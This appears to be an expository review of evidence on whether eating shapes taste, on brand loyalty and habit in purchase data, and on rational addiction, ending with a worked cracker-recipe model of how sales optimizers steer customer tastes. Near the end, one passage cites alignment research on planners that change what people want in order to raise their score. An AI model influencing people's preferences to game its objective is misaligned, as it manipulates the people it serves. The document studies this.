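Changes in liking did not differ significantly between the groups across the four puddings (p = 0.31). The researchers found lower liking for the fat-free pudding only in a separate comparison, which they made because they had predicted that result. For wanting, they report an overall p-value of 0.039, but the test statistic printed beside it, F(3,135) = 2.56, corresponds to about 0.058, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The result for wanting the fat-free pudding alone is much stronger (p = 0.0004), and the argument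 from the ratings depends mostly on it.

Desire for the less sweet juices also fell in both groups, including the group whose yogurts were low in sugar. Something the groups shared must have caused this, such as the passing of time or having tasted the juices before.

The test used to locate regions in the brain scans could also select places where the response rose in both groups, so the evidence for a difference between groups comes from follow-up comparisons at places the test had already selected. A stronger brain response to a milkshake also doesn't show that someone would buy or drink more of it. The trial ended at week eight, so it can't show whether any changes lasted.

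Other trials have found that the amount of fat people eat changes how well they can taste it. *Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception* (Micarelli, Malacrida and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which people became better at tasting a fatty acid after four weeks on a low-fat diet. Four weeks on a high-fat diet made lean participants worse at it but did not affect heavier ones. In the yogurt trial, however, people judged the fattiness of the puddings much as they had before.

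### The Sweet Tooth trial

*The Sweet Tooth Trial*, by Čad, Mars and colleagues, was a larger and longer test of sweetness. For six months, the researchers supplied 180 adults in the Netherlands with about half of their daily calories. Sweet-tasting items made up 7% of the supplied food and drink in one group, 35% in another and 80% in the third. The sweetness came from sugar, low-calorie sweeteners, fruit and dairy, because the trial was testing the effect of sweet taste, not just sugar.

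The team wanted to know whether people would develop a general sweet tooth, so it tested them on foods beyond those it had supplied. Participants rated lemonade, custard and cake, in familiar and unfamiliar flavors, at five levels of sweetness. The researchers also measured what participants took from a breakfast buffet. The three groups did not differ over time in how much sweetness they liked, how strong it seemed or how much sweet food they chose at breakfast. All three came to like the least sweet samples slightly more, possibly from tasting them several times.

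The diets differed less than the researchers had planned. Sweet foods were supposed to provide 10–15% of calories in the low group, 25–30% in the middle group and 40–45% in the high group, but by participants' own records they provided 14%, 21% and 27%. The high group had started at about 23%, so its share rose only about four percentage points. Measured by weight, its sweet intake rose considerably more, from about 14% of everything consumed to 24%. The trial is good evidence that changes of the size adults will tolerate do not greatly alter their taste for sweetness. It is much weaker evidence about a diet that gets 45% of its calories from sweet foods, since no group averaged more than 27%.

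Čad and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a sign that people seek a certain amount of sweetness and resist going far above or below it. As evidence, they point out that both the low and the high groups went back to about their old level once the supplied food stopped, although local supermarkets sold the same products.

The trial's funders included the Dutch government, the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill and Unilever. One of the researchers has current funding from Coca-Cola, and another sits on an advisory board at Mars. *Industry-funded study of the week* (Nestle, 2026) argues that these companies paid for the study because they would prefer that people not worry about sugar.

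Several features of the trial would have made it hard for a funder to change the result. The team registered the trial and followed an analysis plan written in advance, and the analysts at first didn't know which group was which. An outside firm monitored the work. The companies could give only nonbinding advice, while advice from a steering committee of independent scientists was binding. Only 9% of participants correctly guessed what the study was about, so few could have adjusted their ratings to suit it.

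These safeguards do not cover which questions companies choose to fund, or how broadly researchers word their conclusions. Čad and colleagues say they "reject the sweet tooth hypothesis of overweight and obesity", which is a broad conclusion to draw from a four-point rise in sweet calories. But Nestle also overstates their claims. She reads them as saying that eating less sugar won't help, but they accept that too much added sugar is linked to weight gain and support avoiding sugary drinks. She also reports the planned range of sweetness as if participants had eaten it, and so misses the best objection to the trial.

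### Cutting back on sugar

Trials that reduce sugar suggest that perceived sweetness changes more easily than liking. In one by Wise and colleagues, people cut their sugar intake by about 40% for three months. By the third month they rated mildly sweet samples as sweeter than the control group did, but no more or less pleasant. (Micarelli and colleagues say at one point that pleasantness also changed, but the title of Wise's paper says it did not.) Participants later returned to their earlier sugar intake, as did those in the Sweet Tooth trial.

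Trials of drinks have had more mixed results. *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health* (Sung, Heaton and Dus, 2025) describes a 12-month trial in which people replaced sugary drinks. Those who switched to unsweetened drinks became able to detect weaker sweetness and preferred less of it. Those who switched to artificially sweetened drinks also came to prefer less sweetness, which is odd if preference depends only on how much sweetness people taste. In another trial, people who drank water instead of sugary drinks for 12 weeks came to like very sweet solutions less.

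In a third trial, Mah and colleagues had regular drinkers of sweetened beverages reduce the sweetness either at once or in steps. Among Americans used to full-sugar drinks, liking for less sweet drinks fell over six months in those who carried on as before, but not in those who cut back. The researchers found no such change in Mexico.

Čad and colleagues discount the first two of these trials as evidence of a general sweet tooth because the test samples closely resembled the drinks people had given up. The objection is fair for sweetness across the whole diet. But the narrower effect would be enough for a product maker. A soda company would gain if its regular customers came to prefer the sweetness of its soda, even if their taste in cake and custard stayed the same.

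*Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews a year-long trial with a contrary result. Among people who were keeping off lost weight, those told to avoid low-calorie sweeteners came to like pictures of sweet foods more, while those who used sweeteners did not. Going without sweetness may have made it more attractive. The review covers only three European projects, and one of its authors works for Cargill.

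### Salt

Salt preferences change more clearly. According to *Confection Confusion*, people whose diets gradually became less salty found food saltier and came to prefer lower concentrations, while people who ate more salt came to prefer higher ones. Growing tired of the test foods would not explain shifts in both directions.

Estimates of how quickly preferences change vary. *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* reports that eight days of exposure to a less salty flavor can shift the preferred level, and that a "permanent" change in response to salt takes 4 to 12 weeks on a low-sodium diet. Liem and Russell describe changes in liking over 5 to 12 months. "Permanent" probably means for as long as the diet lasts, since the preferred level also rises when people eat more salt.

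People's preference for salt seems to depend on how salty their food tastes rather than on the amount of sodium in their bodies, according to *Reducing Sodium in Foods*. Liem and Russell note that the tongue picks up sodium on the surface of chips more easily than sodium inside bread. Chips might therefore do more than bread to maintain a preference for salt, even if both contained the same amount of sodium.

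Some studies find no shift. Micarelli and colleagues describe a trial in which 26 adults with raised blood pressure ate a fully controlled diet, low in sodium and potassium, for 13 weeks, and their response to salty tastes did not change. *Validation of preferred salt concentration in soup* found no differences in preference between regions of Japan, although people generally believe that the ideal level follows local salt intake. It tested few people in each region and did not record their diets in detail, so it is weak evidence against a link between salt intake and preference.

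When people accept bread with less salt in a study, their tastes have not necessarily changed. *Effect of Salt Reduction on Consumer Acceptance and Sensory Quality of Food* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually halved the salt in breakfast bread over four weeks, and people ate as much of it as before. They may have adapted, or they may never have cared much how salty the bread was. In another test, people liked bread with up to 30% less salt just as much, though they had no time to adapt.

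Eating less salt for a while may not lead people to keep doing so. Maruya, Takachi and colleagues (2020), in *Short-Term Effects of Salt Restriction via Home Dishes Do Not Persist*, followed 195 people in Japan after a three-month program to reduce salt in home cooking, and the early effects faded. They measured sodium in urine rather than how much participants liked salty food, so it is unclear whether the participants' tastes changed and then reverted or never changed.

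### Why salt and sweetness may differ

Experience seems to change people's liking for sweetness less than their liking for salt, and one likely reason is that people are born liking sweetness. The liking for salt seems to depend more on the food. By about age three, children reject salted water, as adults do, but still like salt in foods that are usually salted in their culture. If people learn how salty each food should be, eating saltier or less salty versions can change that.

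Some of the difference between salt and sweetness may come from how the studies were done. Researchers can lower the salt in most of what someone eats, but sweetness is harder to control. *Confection Confusion* notes that food labels list added sugar under dozens of names, and that sweetness also comes from fruit and calorie-free sweeteners. The Sweet Tooth trial supplied half of its participants' calories, yet it changed sweetness intake in the high-sweetness group by only four points. People's liking for salt might look just as stable in a trial that changed their salt intake so little.

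Eating more glutamate, the source of savory or umami taste, does not necessarily make people like it more. Sung and colleagues report that people who consumed more monosodium glutamate became less sensitive to umami and liked it less. In the trial that Micarelli and colleagues describe, people drank broth every day for four weeks, and the change in perceived strength was small and appeared only at the highest concentration.

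### Infants and children

Newborns prefer sugar water to plain water. Liem and Russell report that babies are mostly indifferent to salt in their first days but prefer salty water by about four to six months, apparently without needing to have tasted salt before. Infants also seem indifferent to fat, and one study that followed them to 20 months found no inborn liking for it. Children in many countries prefer sweeter tastes than adults do. No company could have created this general liking for sweetness, but products may teach children which foods should be sweet.

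Reviewers disagree about how much of people's liking for salt is learned. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* attributes it to experience with salty foods after six months of age, while *Sodium Intake and Disease* describes it as partly innate and partly acquired. *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* recommends weaning babies on foods low in salt and sugar, in the hope that they will prefer less of both later in life.

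For sweetness, the evidence for such a lasting effect is weak. Čad and colleagues cite a study linking sugar rationing in the first 1,000 days of life to less diabetes and heart disease almost six decades later. The researchers suggest that rationing permanently weakened people's taste for sweetness, but that is only a possible explanation. A direct study of infants up to 12 months old found no association between their exposure to sweetness and how much they liked it.

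An observational study cited by Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues followed adolescents for four years. Those who ate more fat liked a rich milkshake more and a low-fat, low-sugar one less. Their diets may have changed their tastes, or their tastes may have led them to those diets. In *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life*, a review about obesity rather than taste, Temneanu, Bozomitu and colleagues (2026) argue that food has its most lasting effects on the body in early childhood, but they say most of the evidence on how this happens comes from adults and animals.

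### Which tastes move

| Attribute | What changes, and how far | How fast | Does it move back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | The preferred level usually follows intake, up or down, though some trials find no change | Days to months | Probably, if intake changes again |
| Sweetness across foods | No detectable change in adults' liking | No change within six months | People returned to their old intake |
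| Sweetness of drinks | Some people prefer less after giving up sugary drinks | 12 weeks to a year | Unclear |
| Fat | Less wanting for fat-free pudding; sensitivity rises on low-fat diets | Four to eight weeks | Sensitivity can move both ways; wanting is unclear |
| Umami | Slightly weaker response to strong concentrations | Four weeks | Unclear |
| A flavor paired with caffeine or calories | People consume more, by about half for caffeinated soda, with little or no change in liking | Four to nine days | Unclear |

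The evidence on salt makes it plausible that the tastes of the cracker company's regular buyers have shifted, but most of that evidence comes from changes to whole diets. If a buyer consumes 4 g of sodium a day and eats 30 g of crackers containing 0.7 g of sodium per 100 g, the crackers supply 0.21 g, or about 5% of the total. Making the cracker a fifth saltier would raise that person's daily sodium by only about 1%, probably too little to change how salty they like their food in general.

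Eating the cracker could still change how salty people think a cracker should be. Children like salt in some foods but not in water, which suggests that people learn how salty each food should be separately. The trials of sugary drinks hint that the same is true of sweetness. To find out, the company would need to give its cracker to people who had never eaten it, vary the salt at random and test them again months later.

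## Habit and brand loyalty in purchase records

The taste trials followed at most a few hundred people, mostly for a year or less. Purchase records cover tens of thousands of households, some for years, so economists have used them to look for lasting effects of consumption on a larger scale. In these records, households tend to buy the brand they bought last time, and economists try to work out why.

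A household that buys the same cola every week may have preferred it from the start, or buying it may have made the household more likely to buy it again. Lasting differences between buyers, called heterogeneity, and the causal effect of past purchases on present ones, called state dependence, both produce long runs of the same brand.

### A choice model with a loyalty term

Economists usually assume that a household gives each brand a score on every shopping trip and buys the brand with the highest score:

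score = a − b × price + g × L + chance

Here a is the household's lasting taste for the brand, b is its sensitivity to price, and L is 1 for the brand it bought last time and 0 for the others, so the loyalty term g is a bonus for the last brand. Chance covers everything else, such as mood. In the standard version of the model, if a household likes two equally priced brands equally, the odds that it rebuys the last one are eᵍ to 1. Those odds are even when g is zero and about 4.5 to 1 when g is 1.5.

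Suppose that half of all households choose brand A on 90% of trips and the other half choose it on 10%, and that the last purchase has no effect on either group. In the pooled data, 82% of purchases that follow a purchase of A are also A (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 18% of those that follow a purchase of brand B. A model that assumes all households have the same tastes will estimate a loyalty term of about 1.5, although the true value is zero. The last purchase predicts the next one only because it indicates which group the household belongs to.

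Discounts can help separate the two explanations. When A is on sale, some households that normally buy B will try it. If only lasting tastes matter, their chance of buying A should return to 10% once the sale ends. If buying A creates loyalty, it should stay above 10% for a while.

### Margarine and orange juice

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, applied such a model to 429 households that bought margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice in a Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. They gave each household its own tastes, price sensitivity and loyalty term, and allowed tastes to cluster instead of following a single bell curve. Some households, for example, strongly preferred Shedd's margarine, while others considered it about as good as the alternatives. A single bell curve would represent these two groups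 poorly, and that error could distort the loyalty estimate.

Loyalty remained after these precautions. As a check, Dubé and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips, which keeps the household's tastes but removes any effect of one purchase on the next. The loyalty term no longer improved the model's fit in the shuffled data.

Brand loyalty was about as strong after discounted purchases of orange juice as after others, and only slightly weaker for margarine. This is evidence against another possible explanation for loyalty, that households go through phases of favoring a brand for reasons unrelated to having bought it. A discount would not start such a phase, so if phases explained loyalty, it should disappear after purchases that a discount prompted.

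Some shoppers may rebuy a brand because looking for another takes effort. In an older study that Dubé and colleagues cite, shoppers took an average of 13 seconds from entering an aisle to finishing their choice. A store display makes a rival brand easy to find, so it should weaken loyalty if loyalty is a reluctance to search. Displays made people more likely to buy the displayed orange juice, but they hardly changed the advantage of the brand a household had bought last.

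Shoppers may also stay with a familiar brand because they are unsure how good the others are. In that case the bonus should shrink as they gain experience, but it did not. This test is weaker than the one for search because the brands had been on sale for years, so most households had probably learned about them before the records began.

For the median household, the loyalty bonus was worth 28% of the average price for margarine and 21% for orange juice, or about 63 cents on a $3 carton. For a quarter of households, it was worth at least 75% of the price of margarine and 41% of the price of orange juice. But the model represents the bonus as a single number, so it can't distinguish between people coming to like the juice more and just disliking switching.

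The estimated size of the loyalty bonus also depends on how economists treat the start of the records, since households already had favorite brands by then. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that common shortcuts can distort the estimate by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records.

### Limits on how much loyalty explains

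Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, asked what can be learned from purchase records without assuming a particular equation for the scores. They consider what each household would buy today if it had last bought brand A, and what it would buy if it had last bought brand B. A household is loyal to A if it would buy A in the first case but not in the second. The records can never include both purchases, because the household last bought only one of the brands. Kong and colleagues prove that choice data alone therefore cannot rule out zero loyalty, however long the runs of repeat purchases are.

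More assumptions allow stronger conclusions. In *Dynamic Demand for Differentiated Products with Fixed Effects Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Aguirregabiria shows that four purchases per household are enough to separate habit from lasting tastes of any form, if households choose as the model describes. Kong and colleagues prefer weaker assumptions, one of which uses past prices.

An example adapted from theirs shows how past prices help. Two groups of shoppers choose between a red cola and a blue one, and in week one everyone buys red. In week two, blue is expensive where the first group shops, so they buy red again, but it is cheap where the second group shops, so they switch to blue. In week three, blue is cheap everywhere, yet each group buys the same color as the week before.

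If the groups have the same mix of tastes, and last week's price affects this week's choice only through what people bought, then every choice in week three depended on the previous purchase. If some shoppers in the first group would have bought red in week three whatever they had bought before, the second group would also have included such shoppers, but nobody in the second group bought red that week. The same reasoning rules out shoppers who would have bought blue regardless.

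Real data give a range. Kong and colleagues studied eight categories, using household records from 2004 to 2007. They added two more assumptions: that the pattern of loyalty stays steady over time, and that households that chose a brand last time are at least as inclined toward it as other households. Under these assumptions, loyalty explains between 10.8% and 72.2% of choices. These are the outermost limits across all eight categories, so the middle of the range is not an estimate of how much loyalty explains.

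Kong and colleagues also calculated limits for repeat purchases of the leading brand in each category and checked whether loyalty remained when a rival brand was on display.

| Category and leading brand | Repeat purchases due to loyalty | Lower limit with a rival on display |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee (Maxwell House) | 21–86% | 14% |
| Deodorant (Mennen) | 19–93% | 8% |
| Margarine (Smart Balance) | 13–65% | 5% |
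| Mayonnaise (Hellmann's) | 10–84% | 0% |
| Peanut butter (Skippy) | 14–73% | 20% |
| Spaghetti sauce (Ragú) | 18–59% | 22% |
| Toothbrushes (Colgate) | 6–100% | 0% |
| Yogurt (Yoplait) | 23–78% | 12% |

According to the paper's abstract, loyalty accounts for over 90% of repeat purchases in some categories, but figures this high are upper limits in the table. Sampling error widens the ranges further. The toothbrush row is the least reliable because its data conflicted with some of the assumptions.

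The ranges are still narrow enough to show that a model is wrong. When Kong and colleagues fitted choice models in which every household had the same tastes, the loyalty estimates were above the upper limit in all eight categories. This is the same error as in the example with brands A and B, but in real data.

### When the usual brand runs out

Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, used bottled water shortages before hurricanes as a natural experiment to test whether buying a brand creates loyalty to it. People stocked up before the storm, and some bought a substitute because their usual brand had sold out. If buying the substitute had created loyalty, some households would have kept buying it after the storm. Instead, households immediately returned to their earlier purchasing pattern, and Levine and Seiler detected no loyalty effect.

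Bottled water may be unusual, because it has little taste to get used to. Being forced to take a substitute may also affect people less than choosing a discounted brand does, if loyalty comes partly from feeling committed to one's own choices. The result therefore doesn't overturn the findings on orange juice, but it is a good reason not to assume that every repeat purchase reflects loyalty. State dependence can also apply to stores as well as brands. In a dissertation that includes the hurricane study, Levine (2023) found that it strongly affects where people shop for groceries.

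### People who move between states

These studies measure how one purchase affects the next over a few years at most. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) looked for effects that last for decades. They asked members of a US shopping panel about the places they had lived, and matched the answers to purchases between 2006 and 2008 for 38,098 households and 238 product categories. In each category, they measured the top brand's share of purchases of the top two brands. This share often differs a good deal between states.

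People who moved to another state changed their purchases at once, closing about 60% of the gap between a brand's market share in the old state and in the new one. The remaining 40% took more than 20 years to halve and was still detectable after 50. People who moved at 25 or older also adjusted gradually, so brand preferences do not depend only on childhood.

Bronnenberg and colleagues tested whether the people who moved had unusual tastes to begin with. They looked at 115 households that had moved during the previous year and found that before moving, these households bought much the same brands as other people in their home state. Among brands launched since 1955, where people had lived before a pair of brands existed did not predict which of the two they bought. It should have if movers simply had different tastes.

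### The taste stock

To explain the slow adjustment, Bronnenberg and colleagues use a taste stock, a number that sums up past consumption and affects what the buyer wants now. They call it "brand capital". In their model, a buyer's expected share of purchases going to the top brand is:

share = 0.62 × current conditions + 0.38 × taste stock

"Current conditions" means the share the brand would get from a similar buyer with no purchase history, given its price, advertising and availability in that state. The taste stock is a weighted average of the brand's share of the buyer's purchases in each past year. Each year's weight falls by 2.6% annually, so it halves in about 26 years.

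Suppose someone lives until age 30 in a state where the top coffee brand has a 40% share, then moves to one where it has 70%. Before the move, the person's taste stock and purchase share are both 40%. In the first year after it, the expected share is 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 40, or 58.6%. Each year's purchases raise the taste stock a little, which raises the next year's share. By the model's formula, the share reaches 61.3% after ten years, 63.1% after twenty and 64.4% after thirty. Someone who made the same move at age 10 would reach 63.1% in ten years, because a child has a shorter history to outweigh.

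By the same arithmetic, brief changes have little lasting effect. If a price cut raises a brand's share from 50% to 56.2% for one year, the share falls back to 50.1% when the price returns to normal. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that this slow process differs from the loyalty found for orange juice, where a discount lasting days or weeks can affect the next purchase. The slow process is also consistent with the hurricane result, since a few bottles of another brand would hardly change a taste stock built up over decades.

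Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" to mean willingness to pay, deliberately including the effect of beliefs. Someone who moves and keeps buying their old brand of coffee may like its taste, think it is better made, or remember its advertising. The researchers cite older experiments in which people often could not pick out their preferred brand in a blind tasting. Past experience also affected brand choice more in heavily advertised categories and for products that people consume in company, such as beer and chips. The study is strong evidence that people's histories affect which brands they buy, but it can't show how much of this effect comes from a change in liking.

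### Rational addiction

The taste stock comes from an older theory about harmful habits. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person whose satisfaction at any moment depends on current consumption of a good, c, a stock of past consumption, S, and everything else the person buys. In the simplest version, the stock changes at this rate:

change in S = c − δS

Here δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off. If someone smokes one pack a week and a fifth of the stock wears off each week, the stock settles at five packs, because the one pack lost each week equals the one pack added.

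A larger stock can have two effects at once. Reinforcement means that smoking more now leads to smoking more later. Tolerance means that the same amount of smoking gives less satisfaction than it used to. A regular smoker may enjoy a cigarette less than a beginner does but still lose more by going without it.

The rational buyer in this theory foresees both effects and compares the benefit of each pack with its full price, which is the store price plus the cost of its future consequences. If a pack costs $8 and the buyer expects it to cause $5 of future harm, the full price is $13, whereas a completely shortsighted buyer would consider only the $8.

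Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would increase that person's later consumption. In the version of the theory they solve exactly, this happens when:

(σ + 2δ) × R > H

R is how much a larger stock raises the value of consuming one more unit, H is how quickly the burden of each addition grows as the stock gets larger, and σ is how heavily the person discounts the future. Impatient people are more easily addicted to harmful goods because future harm adds less to the full price they perceive. When reinforcement is strong, there can be a threshold below which consumption falls to zero and above which it rises to a high level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why relatively few people smoke only a little.

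Their definition is much broader than the clinical one used in the dispute over food addiction. It doesn't require craving or failed attempts to stop, and their examples include jogging and religion. It would also cover the salted cracker if eating more now made a buyer eat more later.

Becker and Murphy say that addicts have stable preferences, meaning that the formula relating satisfaction to current consumption (c) and the stock of past consumption (S) stays the same throughout life while the stock changes. By this definition, a buyer who comes to want a saltier cracker has the same preferences as before but a larger stock. If a preference is instead a ranking of options, as in the cracker example, the buyer's preference has changed. Both descriptions imply the same purchases.

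### Do buyers look ahead?

If smokers foresee that smoking now will make them want cigarettes more later, they should cut back when they learn that the price will rise, even before it does. Becker, Grossman and Murphy tested this in 1994 and found that people smoked less in years that preceded higher prices.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubted that smokers could have known about cigarette tax changes in advance. Of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures enacted only eight at least a year before they took effect. The earlier result also reversed when Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own long-term trend.

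Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months between the passage of a cigarette tax increase and the date it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months because people stocked up. In California, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 to 8.71 packs per person just before a 25-cent increase. Since sales were a poor guide to smoking, Gruber and Köszegi turned to birth certificates, which record whether the mother smokes and how much. Smoking among these women fell after a state passed a tax increase but before prices went up, by roughly 0.18% for each 1% of the coming price rise. This is good evidence of foresight, though women who are pregnant or have just given birth may think more about their future smoking than most people do.

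People can look ahead without following a consistent plan. A smoker may intend to quit next year but prefer to put it off again when the time comes. Gruber and Köszegi show that such a person would also react to a future tax, and their data fit this account and Becker and Murphy's equally well. Other evidence favors Gruber and Köszegi's account. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. In one experiment, people trying to cut down tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit, which someone who could follow a plan would have little reason to do.

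Researchers still disagree about how far ahead smokers look. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), Chaloupka found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more shortsightedly than others. In *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes*, Kaestner and Callison report results that generally support the view that smokers look ahead.

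The standard statistical test for rational addiction has a more basic flaw. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared rationally addictive. The test looks for links between present, past and future consumption, and these can appear whenever consumption changes slowly, whatever the reason. Economists have since proposed a different equation, under which milk does not appear addictive.

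Kong and colleagues used the prices of rival brands to test whether shoppers plan ahead when they buy ordinary groceries. Today's price of Skippy should not affect whether a shortsighted shopper prefers buying Jif to buying no peanut butter. It can affect a shopper who plans ahead, because current prices help predict future ones. They found signs of planning in most categories, along with great impatience. Several of their estimates imply that shoppers value next week's satisfaction at less than 90% of this week's. At 90% a week, satisfaction a year away would count for only about 0.4% as much as satisfaction now. But the estimates are not very reliable. For yogurt, one method gave a weekly figure of 96% and another gave 38%.

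### Habit as an automatic response

Economists use the word "habit" whenever past consumption affects present consumption, even if the buyer thinks carefully each time. Psychologists usually use it more narrowly, for a learned link between a cue and an action. A shopper who repeatedly takes the same crackers from the same shelf may come to reach for them on seeing the shelf, without thinking much about whether they are still the best choice.

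The two kinds of habit should respond differently to changes in the shop or the product. Moving the crackers to another aisle should weaken an automatic habit by removing its cue, but it wouldn't affect a taste for salt. If the company makes the recipe worse, a shopper who buys the crackers automatically may keep buying them for some time, while one who buys them for the taste should switch sooner. Repeat purchases can therefore continue after shoppers have come to like a product less.

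The purchase studies give only indirect evidence about cues. People who moved to another state shopped in unfamiliar stores, yet their old brands still influenced what they bought, so an association with a particular shelf cannot explain the effect. A familiar package could still have prompted them, since the same brands were on sale in both states. After the hurricanes, stores put the usual bottles back on the usual shelves and people resumed buying them. An automatic habit would produce this result, but so would a lasting preference for the old brand.

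## What a sales-maximizing designer does when purchases build taste

Purchase records suggest that buying a product can make people more likely to buy it again, though the records seldom show why. If part of the reason is that people's taste changes, a company that chooses the best-selling recipe could choose a different one depending on how long it counts sales. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

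A company can sell its cracker in a plain recipe or an intense one. Its customers have a taste stock, h, which is 0 when they are used to plain crackers and 1 when they are fully used to intense ones. They start at 0. After each period in which the company sells the intense recipe, h moves halfway toward 1. After each period of the plain recipe, it moves halfway toward 0. The average household buys this many packs per period:

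intense recipe: 5 + 3h

plain recipe: 6 − 4h

As people get used to the intense cracker, they buy more of it and would buy less of the plain one.

| Period | h if the company sells intense | Packs, intense | Total, intense | Packs, plain | Total, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.25 | 18.75 | 6 | 18 |

The plain recipe outsells the intense one by 6 packs to 5 in a one-period test and by 12 to 11.5 over two periods. Over three periods, the intense recipe sells more, 18.75 packs to 18. A company might run the longer trial just to get a more reliable result, and it would then choose the recipe that changes people's taste. It would also choose that recipe after a two-period trial if it ignored the first period to let the novelty wear off, because the intense recipe sells 6.5 packs in the second period and the plain one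 sells 6.

If h stayed at 0, the plain recipe would sell one more pack than the intense one in every period and win a trial of any length. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, splits a score into learning, which comes from doing well under current conditions, and steering, which comes from changing those conditions. Over three periods, learning accounts for 15 packs for the intense recipe and 18 for the plain one. Steering adds 3.75 packs to the intense total and nothing to the plain total, so the intense recipe wins only because tastes change.

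### Looking further ahead

A company may count all its future sales but give less weight to later ones. Suppose it values each period's sales at a fraction d of the previous period's. Sales of the intense recipe start 3 packs short of 8, and the shortfall halves every period, so the two totals are:

always intense = 8/(1 − d) − 3/(1 − d/2)

always plain = 6/(1 − d)

The company does better with the intense recipe whenever d is above 0.5. It would prefer the plain one only if it valued a pack sold next period at less than half a pack sold now.

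*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for permanent changes in what a person wants. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a planner that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. But looking further ahead can also discourage influence. In another of the paper's examples, a misleading headline wins a click today but loses the website its readers' trust. A system that counts only the next click chooses that headline, but it would avoid it if it also counted later clicks.

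### Three routes to the intense recipe

The most obvious route is planning. A manager or a program could compare three-period totals from two groups of stores and pick the larger, without knowing that people's tastes had changed. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) contrasts such an experiment with fitting a model to past data. The experiment can capture gains from steering, whereas past data show only how people behaved under earlier choices.

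A company that looks just one period ahead can arrive at the intense recipe by accident. Starting from h = 0, it would always choose the plain recipe. Suppose a supplier fails and the company has to sell the intense recipe for one period. That lifts h to 0.5, well past the switching point of h = 1/7, where 5 + 3h equals 6 − 4h. The intense recipe would then sell 6.5 packs and the plain one only 4, so the company keeps the intense recipe. The managers would probably conclude that they had underestimated demand for intense crackers.

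An optimizer that explores, as Bayesian optimization did with the strange cookie, could do the same thing without an accident. A tasting session with a few volunteers would hardly affect customers in general, but a trial in shops could.

If the company returns to the plain recipe when h is 1, it sells 2, 4 and 5 packs per household in the next three periods. That is 13 fewer in total than if it had stayed with the intense recipe, which would have sold 8 in each period. A short-sighted company would not choose the plain recipe again until after those three periods, when h has fallen to 0.125. Plain sales never rise above 6 packs per period, so a company interested only in sales has no reason to go back.

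Competition can also favor the intense recipe when companies never plan or test anything. Suppose many companies, each with its own customers, choose a recipe at random and stick to it, and any company that sells an average of fewer than 6.1 packs a period over the first three periods closes. Those with the intense recipe average 6.25 and survive, while those with the plain one average 6 and close.

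Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described this kind of selection. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only those on that road are still driving, and they look wise although they were lucky. He argued that companies survive if they make a profit, whatever their motives or foresight.

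Which recipe survives also depends on how long companies can afford weak early sales. If lenders closed every company that sold fewer than 5.5 packs in its first period, they would close all the companies using the intense recipe.

A product can change customers' tastes by any of these routes without anyone intending it, so its success is poor evidence that its maker planned the change. Even a long record of success may reflect luck. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Borel, in which two million people pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

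### Performative prediction and auto-induced shift

Machine-learning researchers study systems that change the data used to judge them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also unintentionally defeat itself, as when a navigation app recommends the fastest road and thereby fills it with traffic (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

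The idea is much older than machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts change the economy and so cannot be reliable. In the 1950s, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. The same distinction works for recipes. Let S(r, h) be the sales of recipe r at taste stock h, and let h_r be the level at which taste settles if the company keeps selling r. For every alternative recipe q:

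r is stable if S(r, h_r) ≥ S(q, h_r)

r is optimal if S(r, h_r) ≥ S(q, h_q)

Both crackers are stable. At h = 0 the plain one sells 6 packs and the intense one would sell 5, while at h = 1 the intense one sells 8 and the plain one would sell 2. Only the intense one is optimal, because it sells 8 packs rather than 6. "Optimal" here refers only to sales, so customers may or may not be better off.

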